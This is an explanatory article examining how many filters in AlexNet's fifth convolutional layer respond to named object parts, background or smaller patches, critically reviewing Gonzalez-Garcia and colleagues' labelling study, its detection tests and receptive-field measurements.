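# How many filters in an image classifier respond to object parts, to background or to smaller patches

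## What is a filter, and what would it mean for one to track a part?

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which detects patterns in the output of the layer below. The pattern detectors are called filters, and a single layer can have hundreds. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each filter detects, by adjusting the network's internal numbers until it labels example photographs correctly. Computer vision now also uses a newer design, the vision transformer, but Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a current textbook chapter, still describes convolutional networks as one of the field's foundations.

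Since about 2013, researchers have asked what individual filters come to detect, and in particular whether some detect the parts of objects that people have names for, such as wheels, legs and heads. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) made the best-known attempt to count such filters in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* They estimated that 7% of the filters in one layer detect such parts, averaged over kinds of object. Other ways of counting give quite different figures.

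The network in that count was AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It won that year's ImageNet contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Its five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. Three layers of another type then turn the result into one score per class. Newer networks are larger and more accurate, but AlexNet is simple enough to follow step by step.

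### From photograph to feature map

AlexNet takes in a colour photograph as a square of 227 by 227 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A first-layer filter is a small block of weights, 11 pixels wide and 11 high. The network lays this block over one corner of the image, multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it, and adds up the products and a constant. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a dark area to the left of a bright one. The network changes negative sums to zero, and the result is the filter's activation at that position.

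The block then moves four pixels along and the calculation repeats with the same weights, until it has covered a grid of 55 by 55 positions. The resulting 3,025 activations form the filter's feature map, which shows where in the photograph a pattern occurs and how strongly. Sliding one small set of weights over a whole image in this way is called convolution. Because the weights don't change, a filter that detects an edge in one corner also detects it anywhere else, and if the car in the picture moves to the right, the activations move with it.

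The first layer's 96 filters produce 96 feature maps. Second-layer filters slide over those maps instead of over pixels, so they detect combinations of simple patterns, such as corners. Layers 3, 4 and 5 repeat this process on increasingly complex input. After some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which makes the maps coarser. From layer 3 onwards, every map is a 13 by 13 grid, and one step on the grid corresponds to 16 pixels in the photograph.

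One example is a fifth-layer filter that responds to wheels, applied to a side view of a car. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found some filters that responded to wheels on both cars and bicycles. The filter's weights cover a window of 3 by 3 grid positions in the maps of layer 4. Over the sky or the roof, those maps contain little that matches the weights, so the activation is zero or close to it. Over the front wheel, several of the maps have high values at once and in the right arrangement, so the activation is much higher. The finished map has 169 numbers. In the clearest case, nearly all of them are small, with one peak over each wheel. The other 255 filters in the layer produce their own maps from the same photograph, and the score for "car" can depend on all of these maps.

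### How much of the photograph lies behind one activation

The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. For a first-layer filter, that is the 11-by-11 patch under the weights. The field grows in higher layers because each filter reads a window of activations that have receptive fields of their own. In layers 4 and 5, the window is three positions wide, so it extends one grid step of 16 pixels further on each side than a single position and adds 32 pixels to the width. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) lists the sizes for AlexNet: 99 pixels on a side in layer 3, 131 in layer 4 and 163 in layer 5. The receptive field reaches 195 pixels only after the final pooling step, although people often give that figure for the last convolutional layer. A square that size covers about three quarters of the input image.

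These theoretical sizes include every pixel that could affect a filter's activation, however slightly. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured which pixels actually do. For each filter, they picked the images with the highest activations from a pool of 200,000. They then made about 5,000 copies of each image, covering a different place in each copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and recorded how far the activation changed. A large change meant that the covered pixels mattered. They centred the results on the position of the filter's peak activation and averaged them over its top images to get an actual receptive field. For the last layer after pooling, this field was about 70 pixels on a side, with a spread of roughly 22, and had about an eighth of the theoretical field's area.

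| AlexNet layer | Filters | Feature map | Theoretical field (Long and colleagues) | Measured field (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 11 px | – |
| 2 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 51 px | – |
| 3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 px | 51 px |
| 4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 px | 60 px |
| 5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 163 px | – |
| 5, after pooling | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 px | 70 px |

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* why the outer pixels have so little influence. A pixel affects an activation through every route to it through the layers, and pixels near the centre have far more routes. In their simplest model, all weights are equal. With five such layers in one dimension, each with a window three positions wide, eleven pixels can reach the output, the outermost by one route each and the middle one by 51. With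 many layers, the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so deeper networks use a smaller fraction of their theoretical field. Training widens the curve somewhat. In a network for labelling street scenes, the effective field grew from 100 pixels across to almost 150, out of a theoretical 505.

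This leaves some doubt about what the wheel filter responds to. On a car that fills the frame, a 195-pixel square covers the wheel, the doors and a good deal of road, whereas a 70-pixel square covers little more than the wheel and its surroundings. Even the smaller square can contain the wheel arch and the line where tyre meets asphalt, and either could drive the activation. The measured figure is also an average over the images that the filter responds to most, and a patch of 11 pixels may be too small to reveal an influence that many pixels share. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also point out that a filter's peak can be off-centre, for instance towards the bottom of a part, while keeping the same position from image to image.

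A layer can carry precise information about parts. Long and colleagues cut photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and replaced each with an average of the patches whose activations were most similar in a large collection. A cat's eyes and nose were replaced by other eyes and noses in the right places, although the theoretical receptive fields extended far beyond the patches. But the comparison used all the filters of a layer together, so the pattern across many filters could have identified the eye even if no single filter was specific to eyes.

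### Parts, pieces of parts and background

A semantic part is a region of an object that people have a name for, such as a car's wheel or door handle. A sub-part patch is a recurring region smaller than a named part, such as the bottom of a wheel. A background patch lies outside the object, like the road under the car. Whether a region counts as a part or a sub-part depends more on whether it has a name than on its geometry. A filter for tyres is therefore a part filter, but a filter for the lower third of a wheel is not, though the two may respond to mostly the same pixels.

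A filter tracks a part if its strongest activations fall on that part in most of the images examined. Each study sets its own cut-off for "most". A single peak over one wheel is weak evidence that a filter tracks wheels, because a filter that responds to dark curved shapes would also produce it.

There is no reason to expect filters to match named parts. Training compares the network's class scores with the correct label and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. A few of the 1,000 classes are themselves parts, such as "car wheel", but a photograph labelled "sports car" has nothing marking its wheels. The AlexNet in the 2016 count also had a second round of training, to locate objects, which used boxes drawn around whole cars but not around their parts. Any pattern that helps to separate cars from everything else lowers the error. The curve of a wheel arch may do that as well as the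 whole wheel, and so may a stretch of road if most cars in the photographs stand on one. Zhou and colleagues argue that the mouth, eyes and nose are named, functional parts of a face, but the regions that matter for recognition may be different ones. Since the pieces of an object keep a fairly fixed arrangement, many ways of dividing it up could support recognition about equally well.

However, named parts should be useful to a classifier. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note that parts vary less in appearance than whole objects and are less affected by changes of pose. A wheel detector could also serve for cars, buses and bicycles. Part filters are therefore plausible but not guaranteed, and finding out how common they are requires examining the filters.

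### The early visualisations

The belief that such filters are common goes back to pictures like those in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Zeiler and Fergus used a network much like AlexNet and devised a way to show what caused a given activation. They set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, down to the pixels. This produced an image of the structures that caused the activation. For a random selection of filters in each layer, they showed the nine strongest activations from a set of 50,000 photographs. Layer 2 filters responded to corners and edges, and layer 3 filters to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had filters for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had filters for whole keyboards and dogs. The reconstructions also showed that one layer 5 filter was responding to the grass behind the objects,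 which was hard to tell from its top nine photographs because they seemed to have little in common.

They also slid a grey square across photographs to see how the output changed. On a picture of a car, the most active fifth-layer filter responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. So what a filter responds to can differ from what the classifier relies on. In another test, they covered the same facial feature in photographs of five dogs. Covering an eye or the nose changed the layer-5 activations more consistently across dogs than covering random spots did, which they took as a sign that the network matches up parts to some degree. But the test used only five dogs and, like the one with the cat's eyes, measured a whole layer rather than single filters.

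In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked backward from the network's output. They started with a blank image and changed its pixels step by step to raise the score for one class, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. This produced a picture of what the network associates with that class. For a given photograph, they also computed how much a small change in each pixel would change the class score, which gave a map of the pixels that affect the score most.

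Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues cite both works as having suggested, from a few images, that semantic parts emerge in networks. That seems fair for Zeiler and Fergus. They showed some convincing filters but gave no count, and a filter's top nine images out of 50,000 don't show what else it responds to. The description fits Simonyan and colleagues less well, because their pictures come from class scores and they did not examine single filters. A map that lights up on a dog's head shows that the head matters for the score "dog". The map could look the same whether one filter detects heads or fifty filters each detect a fragment of one.

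### Share of filters and share of parts

Part detectors can be counted as the share of a layer's filters that respond to any named part, or as the share of named parts that have a filter responding to them. The two are easy to confuse, but a network can detect every part of a car even if few of its filters are part filters. Suppose a car has ten named parts and layer 5 has 256 filters. If 20 filters respond to wheels and the rest to no named part, about 8% of the filters are part filters and 10% of the parts have one. If instead each of the ten parts has exactly one filter, only about 4% of the filters are part filters, but every part has one.

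The two shares also require different evidence. To measure what share of parts have a filter, a researcher needs photographs with the parts marked, and the result covers only those parts. Such photographs are not enough to measure what share of filters respond to a part, because a filter may respond to something that nobody marked. For example, the car's door handle was not marked in the photographs Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used, so they asked people to look at the filters' responses and name what they saw. Their 7% is a share of filters, measured per class from images of one kind of object at a time. Network Dissection, a later and largely automatic method, scores each filter over images of all kinds.

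Three measures recur in this work. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area score one third, which is below the 0.4 threshold at which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues accept that a filter has found a part. Average precision (AP) is the fraction of a detector's hits that are correct, averaged over levels of recall, where recall is the fraction of the true parts it has found. Both misses and false alarms lower AP. Ablation means setting a filter's feature map to zero and running the network again to measure how much the score for a class drops.

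## What did people see when they labelled every filter, class by class?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues got their 7% by asking two people to look at the strongest responses of every filter in AlexNet's fifth layer and name what those responses had in common. They asked people because PASCAL-Part, the collection of photographs with outlined parts that they used elsewhere in the study, lacks many parts that have names.

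### The question sheets

The network's second round of training was on the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The labelling covered 16 of them: aeroplanes, bicycles, birds, bottles, buses, cars, cats, cows, dogs, horses, motorbikes, people, potted plants, sheep, trains and television monitors. It left out boats, chairs, dining tables and sofas, which had no outlined parts in the data.

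The researchers cut the box around each object out of its photograph, with a small margin, and stretched the crop to the network's fixed input size, so a distant car and a near one fill the same square. Wheels therefore have roughly the same size and position in most car crops, which makes them easier for a filter with a fixed window to match.

Each question concerned one filter and one class, for example filter 186 and cars. From all the car crops, the researchers picked the ten that activated filter 186 most strongly and put them on one sheet. They darkened each part of a crop in proportion to how inactive the filter was there, so that only areas with high activation stood out. Because the feature map is coarse, they interpolated between its values to get smooth bright regions. They marked the peak with a green square.

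The annotator had to decide whether the bright areas covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten crops. There were five possible answers:

- yes, a semantic part
- yes, background
- yes, something else
- no
- not sure

After each "yes", the annotator typed a name for the concept. The seven-out-of-ten rule was meant to separate filters that consistently respond to wheels, for example, from filters that respond to many different things and only occasionally to a wheel.

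The 256 filters and 16 classes gave 4,096 questions, one for each pair of filter and class. Two expert annotators labelled eight classes each, plus one class from the other's half, so 512 questions had two independent answers. The annotators chose the same one of the five answers for 79% of those questions.

### The average shares

| Answer | Average share | Filters per class | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
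| Semantic part | 7% | 18 | cat's face, person's arm, bicycle wheel |
| Background | 3% | about 8 | grass (cow crops), road (motorbike crops) |
| Something else | 10% | about 26 | white colour (person crops), legs and beak together (bird crops) |
| No consistent concept | 78% | about 200 | – |

For an average class, about one filter in five had a consistent concept, and about a third of those responded to a part. Every filter counts equally in these shares, however little it contributes to recognition. Among the few filters that matter most for a class, 40% responded to parts.

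The shares add up to 98%. The "not sure" answers probably account for most of the missing 2%, and rounding may explain the rest. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues write that they rejected the "not sure" answers, but *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection* (Gonzalez-Garcia, 2017), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, shows them as a separate slice in its charts.

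In their conclusions, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report that 13% of the filters respond to "other concepts". This figure includes both the 10% for "something else" and the 3% for background, so adding another 3% for background would count those filters twice.

### What counted as "something else"

Colours and textures were the most common concepts in this group. On people, for instance, filter 66 responded to white areas. The group also included pieces of parts, such as the area between a dog's eyes and nose (filter 196), and combinations of parts, such as a bird's legs and beak (filter 184). Some filters responded to a region that straddled the object's edge, such as the top of a train together with the sky above it (filter 4).

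The researchers did not break the 10% down further. Colours and textures came up most often, so pieces of parts can make up at most half of it, or 5% of the filters for an average class. That would suggest that pieces of parts are no more common than named parts.

But the annotators also labelled many small patches as "semantic parts", because the test was whether the region had a name. The researchers counted 29 parts that the annotators named and PASCAL-Part lacks. Five are on bicycles: the frame, hub, spokes, tyre and tube, most of which are pieces of a wheel. Four are on bottles: the base, neck, shoulder and finish (the rim that takes the cap). PASCAL-Part outlines the area containing all four as a single part, the bottle's body. On horses and dogs, the forehead counted as a part, though it is only a piece of the head.

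A dog's forehead therefore went under parts, and the area between the eyes and the nose went under "something else". A dog breeder, who calls the dip between forehead and muzzle the "stop", might have put both under parts. An annotator who knew fewer words for the pieces of a bicycle would have labelled fewer filters as parts. The 7% is best read as the share of filters that respond to a region with a familiar name, whatever its size.

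Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that many of the extra parts turned up because they have distinctive shapes. Aeroplane noses resemble cones, car fenders half circles and motorbike rims full circles, while car grilles and train windows form grids. If they are right, some of these filters may detect only the shape, which the annotator then labelled as a part. The annotator could not tell the difference from the sheets, because most of the large half circles in a set of car crops are fenders. Such a filter still meets the study's definition of a part filter, since its strongest activations fall on the part, but this doesn't show that the network has anything like a concept of a fender.

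### Seven per cent of what?

The researchers worked out the share of part filters for each class and then averaged the 16 results. In effect, they counted pairs of a filter and a class. Eighteen part filters in each of 16 classes make 288 pairs out of 4,096, or 7%.

Those 288 pairs could come from as few as 18 filters or as many as all 256. The same 18 filters might respond to parts in every class, while the other 238 never do. Or every filter might respond to a part in at least one class, and some in two or more. The average is 7% either way, so we can't tell from it what share of the layer's filters ever respond to a part.

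According to Gonzalez-Garcia, 131 of the layer's 256 filters (51%) were part filters for at least one class. Each of these was a part filter for 2.2 classes on average.

The per-class average also can't be high if filters are specialised. Suppose every filter in a layer perfectly detected one part of one class, such as cats' ears or car doors. Spread evenly across the classes, 256 such filters would give 16 per class, or 6.25%, slightly less than AlexNet's 7%. The 125 filters without a part show that AlexNet's fifth layer is not like this, but the 7% alone would not have ruled it out.

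The 78% is the share of filters with no consistent concept within a given class, so it can include filters that have one in other classes. A filter that responds only to wheels, for example, has nothing to respond to in crops of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues mention no minimum activation for the sheets, so the annotator presumably saw the filter's ten highest activations on cats, however weak they were, and correctly answered "no". A perfect wheel detector would get that answer for all the animals, and for bottles, potted plants and monitors. The share with no consistent concept in any of the 16 classes can be at most 49%, because the other 51% had a part in at least one. It is lower if some of the remaining 125 filters responded to grass or to a colour.

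The classes share part filters more than they would by chance. Assigning 18 part labels at random in each class would have given about 176 different part filters, while complete sharing would have given 18. The actual figure is 131, which Gonzalez-Garcia takes as a sign of significant overlap, but it is much closer to the random figure than to complete sharing. A typical part filter is useful as a part detector for only a couple of classes.

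The 51% also comes from the more lenient of the two rules. Each filter had 16 chances to qualify and needed only one, so small labelling errors add up. If the annotators wrongly saw a part on one sheet in a hundred, about 15% of the filters that respond to no part would still get a part label for at least one class. The true share of filters that respond to a part in at least one class could well be a few points below 51%.

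### Labels that change with the class

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compared the labels that each filter received for different classes and found that background filters were consistent. A filter that responded to grass around one kind of object also did so for most other outdoor classes. Many colour filters also kept the same label across classes. These findings come from inspection, and the paper gives no numbers for them. If much the same filters respond to background in every outdoor class, the whole layer may not have many more background filters than the eight or so found for an average class. The number of part filters, by contrast, rises from 18 for one class to 131 for all of them. The gap between parts and background would then be much wider across the whole layer than in the per-class shares of 7% and 3%.

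Part filters were less consistent. Some responded to the same part on several kinds of object, such as filter 236, which responded to the legs of cows, sheep and horses. But another filter responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Under the study's rules, all three labels are correct, and this filter contributes three of the 288 pairs.

It is hard to say what that filter detects. Leg and paw may differ only in the annotators' choice of words, but a wheel is clearly different. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the filter responds to several types of stimulus, possibly because of some higher-order pattern that people are not aware of. The pattern could simply be contact with the ground. Wheels, legs and paws are all at the bottom of the object, and a filter for a dark shape that ends at a flat surface might respond to all three. Crops of a car on a lift or a cat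 held in the air could have tested this, but the experiment included none.

If the filter detects contact with the ground, it has one consistent meaning, which all three labels miss. If it responds to unrelated things, it is polysemantic, and calling it a part filter for each class hides the mixture. Labelling one class at a time can't distinguish between these cases, because no annotator saw the wheels and the paws on the same sheet. It also favours the part label, because a filter only has to respond more strongly to wheels than to other things in car crops, and it can respond to anything elsewhere.

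### How reliable the labels are

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call the 79% agreement high. It is less impressive than it sounds, because "no" was the answer to most questions, and two people who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by accident. If each annotator had picked answers blindly in the average proportions, they would have agreed on about 62.5% of the questions, nearly always on "no". The usual correction for this is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

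(0.79 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call 0.44 moderate. The result is approximate, because the proportions for the two classes that both annotators labelled may have differed from the average.

The annotators disagreed on about 108 of the 512 shared questions. At a rate of 7%, only about 36 of those 512 would have had a part as the answer. The researchers do not say how many disagreements were about parts. If one in ten were, one annotator's share of part filters could have been two percentage points higher than the other's. The agreement figure also covers only the type of answer, so two annotators who both chose "semantic part" but typed different names would still have counted as agreeing.

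Apart from those two classes, each class had a single annotator. If one annotator was quicker to see a pattern than the others, that would show up as a difference between classes. Comparing labels across classes has the same problem, since "leg" and "paw" may have come from different people.

Ten crops per sheet also make a coarse test. If the crops behave like random draws, a filter whose strong activations fall on wheels half of the time will still reach the cut-off of seven out of ten on about one sheet in six, while one that lands on wheels 80% of the time will miss it on about one sheet in eight. But because there are so many more non-part filters than part filters, even a small share of non-part filters passing by chance could add noticeably to the 7%.

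However, the crops were the ten with the highest activations, where a filter is most likely to look consistent, rather than a random sample. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that this made it easier for a filter to qualify. Their other test used every marked example of a part and penalised false alarms, and by that standard only 34 of 105 parts had a reasonable detector.

The bright areas on the sheets showed where a filter was active, but its receptive field reached well beyond them. An annotator who saw a bright patch on a wheel would naturally type "wheel", even if something next to the wheel had caused the activation. Covering parts of the crop, as Zhou and colleagues did with whole photographs, would have helped to show which of the two the filter was responding to.

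The crops matter most for the 3% of filters that responded to background. A box drawn around an object contains little background, mostly in the margin, the corners and gaps such as those between a cow's legs or inside a bicycle frame. Gonzalez-Garcia remarks that a significant number of filters responded to these areas anyway. Whole photographs would contain far more grass, road and sky, and more filters might have had their strongest activations there, so the 3% probably understates how many filters would respond to background in an ordinary scene.

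All of these figures come from one layer of one small network, AlexNet. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran their automatic part test on other layers and on several other networks, including VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers to AlexNet's five. They did not repeat the human labelling on any of them. The AlexNet they labelled had also been trained on boxes drawn around objects, which they expected to encourage part filters. An AlexNet trained only to classify whole photographs might have had a different share of part filters.

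## How many named parts have a detector in the network?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction from the labelling described above, starting with parts instead of filters. They took 105 parts that people had already outlined in photographs, searched AlexNet for the filters that detected each part best, and measured how well those filters did. In the fifth layer, 34 of the parts had a reasonably reliable detector.

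The outlines came from PASCAL-Part, which *Detect What You Can* (2014) introduced. The researchers drew a box around each outline and merged labels that differed only in position, so that the front-left and back-right wheels of a car both became "car wheel". In the first version of their paper, 34 of 123 parts passed, compared with 34 of 105 in the final version. The share rose from 28% to 32% because the list got shorter. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2017) explain in *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts* that they reached 105 by dropping parts that averaged no more than 15 pixels in width and height, such as birds' eyes, and parts with fewer than ten examples, such as bicycle headlights.

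The share of parts that have a detector depends on which parts are listed. Pascal Panoptic Parts, a newer set of outlines, divides 16 kinds of object into 194 parts. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) uses it to test current models. A list with more small parts would probably have given a lower share than 32%.

### Turning a filter into a detector

The network again received crops of single objects, stretched to a fixed size. To test a filter on cow heads, the researchers used only crops of cows. They counted a detection at every position in the filter's feature map where the activation was higher than at neighbouring positions. Each detection gave a box in the photograph with the size and location of that position's receptive field.

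Few parts are large enough to reach an IoU of 0.4 with the receptive field of a layer-5 filter, which is a square at least 163 pixels wide. A part inside that square has to cover 40% of its area, which takes a part of about 103 by 103 pixels, nearly half the width of the crop. A filter that responded to every horse's ear and to nothing else would score zero because the ears are too small.

The researchers therefore fitted a regression, a formula that moves and resizes the box, for every pair of a filter and a part. Its input is eleven numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of the peak, and the nine activations in the 3-by-3 neighbourhood around it. Its output is four numbers: how far to shift the box horizontally and vertically, and its new width and height. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the best weights *w* are those that minimise

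Σₖ aₖ (tₖ − w · γₖ)²

The sum is over all training examples, which are peaks whose receptive field is centred inside a marked box of the part. For training example *k*, γₖ is the list of eleven inputs, tₖ is the correct output (such as the true width of the part), and aₖ is the activation at the peak. The squared term is the error, and multiplying it by aₖ gives stronger responses more weight in the fit.

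Suppose a filter always peaks at the bottom of a wheel. The regression learns to move the box up and shrink it to the size of a wheel, so the filter is credited with finding wheels. If the filter instead peaks at the bottom of one wheel, the top of the next and the middle of a third, no single formula fits them all well. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues argue that a filter should count as a part detector if it responds at the same relative place on many examples. But the regression also applies the same formula to peaks that have nothing to do with wheels, producing wheel-sized boxes in the wrong places.

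The researchers removed near-duplicate boxes and counted a detection as correct if its IoU with a marked example of the part was at least 0.4. They then computed the filter's AP over all the crops. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) had already scored single AlexNet filters by AP, but for whole objects. By their measure, only a few kinds of object, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a fifth-layer filter that worked well as a detector on its own.

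### Combining filters

One filter may respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for the set of filters that together detected each part best. They pooled the boxes from all the filters in a set. A layer of 256 filters has about 10⁷⁷ possible sets, too many to try, so they searched with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection.

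The algorithm starts with 200 random sets and runs for 100 generations. Each filter has a 2% chance of being in any starting set, which gives about five filters per set. In each generation, the algorithm scores every set by the AP of its pooled boxes and is more likely to pick sets with higher scores as parents of the next generation. Pairs of parents exchange some filters, and random changes add or drop others. In the first version of the paper, the best sets for layer 5 contained 18 filters on average.

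| Method, layer 5 | Mean AP over parts |
|---|---|
| Best single filter, no regression | 6.1% |
| Best single filter, with regression | 19.0% |
| Several filters, chosen for their individual scores | 18.8% |
| Several filters, chosen by the genetic algorithm | 24.2% |
| All filters at once | 9.2% |

Regression accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the filters could detect only large parts, such as a bird's torso or a bottle's body. Combining filters adds another five points, but only if the filters complement each other. The filters with the best individual scores tend to find the same easy examples, so combining them adds false alarms and few new detections. More than half of the filters the genetic algorithm picked were not among the top individual scorers.

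The gain from combining filters may be partly due to chance. The researchers fitted the regressions, chose the sets and computed the scores on the same photographs, which the network had also seen in training. With so many possible sets, some will score well on those photographs by chance, especially for parts with few examples.

However, an independent experiment also found that parts are spread over several filters. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) treated the activations of all the filters at one position in VGG16 as a single pattern. They clustered the patterns from images of one kind of object and used each cluster as a detector. They used part labels only to choose the best cluster for each part. Across 35 car parts, the best cluster had a mean AP of 53%, compared with 36% for the best single filter.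 This method uses neither regression nor a genetic algorithm, so neither can explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its centre was within 56 pixels of the true position, whatever the size of the box. By that rule, the best single filter for car wheels had an AP of 86%. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested VGG16 with boxes and an IoU of 0.4, the best filter for car wheels in the corresponding layer had an AP of 31%. The photographs and the final training of the networks also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring rule, because filters are much better at indicating roughly where a part is than how far it extends.

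### Thirty-four parts or seventy-one

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say that a part "emerges" if the best set of layer-5 filters detects it with an AP above 30%, a threshold they call generous. The first version of the paper lists every part's score. The 34 parts that pass are mostly large regions: nine torsos or bodies, seven heads, nine sides of buses, cars and trains, and three kinds of wheel. The other six are a dog's muzzle, a horse's legs, a person's hair, a flowerpot, the plant in it and a television screen.

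| Part | Best filter, layer 1 | Best filter, layer 5 | Best set, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 48.7% | 65.2% | 72.3% |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2% | 57.1% | 63.2% |
| Car door | 5.3% | 16.5% | 24.0% |
| Horse ear | 0.9% | 6.1% | 6.6% |

Across all parts, the correlation between AP and size is 0.7, so size accounts for about half of the variation in AP. Part of this effect comes from the scoring. Neighbouring positions in the layer-5 grid are 16 pixels apart, so a peak can easily be off by 8 pixels both horizontally and vertically. For an ear 20 pixels wide, that error gives a box of the right size an IoU of only 0.22, and the detection fails. For a torso 100 pixels wide, the IoU is still 0.73. The regression can correct some of these errors but not all. Size doesn't explain all the differences, since bicycle wheels score far higher than aeroplane wings, and parts that matter more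 for recognition also tend to score higher.

The scores for layer 1 raise a more serious doubt about the large parts. A layer-1 filter covers 11 by 11 pixels and responds to edges or colours, so it can't recognise a horse's torso. Yet the best one detects horse torsos with an AP of 48.7%, two thirds of the AP of the best layer-5 set. This is possible because the images are cropped so that the horse fills the frame. Its torso is then nearly always in about the same place and about the same size, and the regression can learn to put a box there whatever the filter responds to. Ten of the 34 parts pass the 30% threshold with a single layer-1 filter, including the body of a bottle, at 73%.

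Bicycle wheels and people's heads are much better evidence. Between layer 1 and layer 5, AP rises from 14% to 57% for wheels and from 7% to 58% for heads, which the shape of the crop can't explain. A single filter detects heads so well that the genetic algorithm found no better set. If the ten parts that edge filters can "detect" don't count, the number of parts with a learned detector is closer to 24 than to 34. Excluding them is probably too strict, because the scores for most of them also rise considerably by layer 5.

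The researchers also measured recall, counting a part as covered if the filters found more than half of its examples, regardless of how many false alarms they produced. By this criterion, 71 of the 105 parts are covered, so at least 37 of the covered parts have an AP of 30% or less.

A part can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose there are 100 car doors and a set of filters produces 400 boxes, 60 of them on doors. The recall is 60%, so the part is covered, but only 15% of the boxes are correct. If the correct boxes are spread evenly from the strongest detections to the weakest, the AP is 0.6 × 15%, or 9%. If the 60 strongest detections were all correct, the AP would be 60%.

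Car doors are a real example. The best set of filters finds as many as 80% of them, but its AP is only 24% because the filters also respond to other things. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the network has filters that cover many parts but don't respond exclusively to them, which makes them weak detectors. The data fit that conclusion, although 71 is a lenient count, since a set of filters that put boxes all over a car would cover its doors even if it had learned nothing about doors.

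The 30% AP threshold may also be stricter than it sounds. In their 2017 study, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained an AlexNet specifically to detect the same 105 parts. Its mean AP was only 22.1%, below the threshold, compared with 48.5% for a network of the same design trained to detect whole objects. The original filters scored 24.2%, but this doesn't show that they were better at the task, because the 2017 detector had to find parts in unseen photographs, without being given the box around the object, and needed an IoU above 0.5. Still, its low score shows that many parts are hard to detect, so a low AP for a filter doesn't prove that the network does not respond to the part.

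### Layers, architectures and training tasks

Higher layers detect parts better. In the first version of the paper, the mean AP of the best sets of filters rises from 13.1% in layer 1 to 18.5%, 22.9%, 24.3% and 27.3% in layers 2 to 5. The layer 5 figure is higher than the 24.2% in the final version, apparently because the first version averaged over kinds of object rather than over parts. Combining filters also helps more in higher layers. It adds 4.6 points in layer 5 but only 0.6 in layer 1, because edge filters are too far from being part detectors for combining them to help much.

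Very small parts don't follow this pattern. In VGG16, a single filter in the fourth block of layers detects cats' eyes with an AP of 23.8%, while the best set of filters in the last layer reaches 2.7%. For dogs' eyes, the AP is highest in the third block, at 16.2%, and falls below 1% in the last. The maps in the middle layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields, which suit an eye better. A network may therefore have filters for small parts that a test of its last layer misses. This doesn't change the count for AlexNet, though, because every part that passes the 30% threshold in a lower layer also passes it in layer 5.

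The final version of the paper compares the last convolutional layers of four networks:

| Network | Training task | Mean AP over parts |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognising scenes | 18.1% |
| AlexNet | Classifying images | 23.2% |
| AlexNet | Detecting objects | 24.2% |
| VGG16 | Detecting objects | 26.1% |

VGG16 has more than twice as many convolutional layers as AlexNet but scores only two points higher. The lead may not come from depth, because VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 filters to choose from, while AlexNet's has 256.

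The researchers had expected training on object boxes to help, but it made a difference of only one point compared with image classification. This is a weak test of whether the training task matters, because the detection network was an image classifier before its second round of training. Agrawal and colleagues found that such a second round made AlexNet's filters noticeably more specific to one kind of object only in the fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones. The difference may be small because the fifth layers of the two networks are very similar.

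The scene-recognition network differs more. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take its lower score to mean that networks learn parts to the extent that their task requires them. A network that has to tell kitchens from bedrooms needs to recognise some objects but has less use for their parts. The difference is proportionally larger when measured from the score that edge filters alone would get. By the scores in the first version, AlexNet's edge filters would average roughly 10% over the 105 parts. If the scene network has a similar baseline, it scores about 8 points above that, compared with 14 for the detection network.

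The lower score could also be due to the test images, which were all crops with one object filling the frame. The network learned from photographs of whole scenes, so its filters might detect wheels better in a street scene than in a close-up of a car. The experiment can't separate this effect from a real lack of part detectors.

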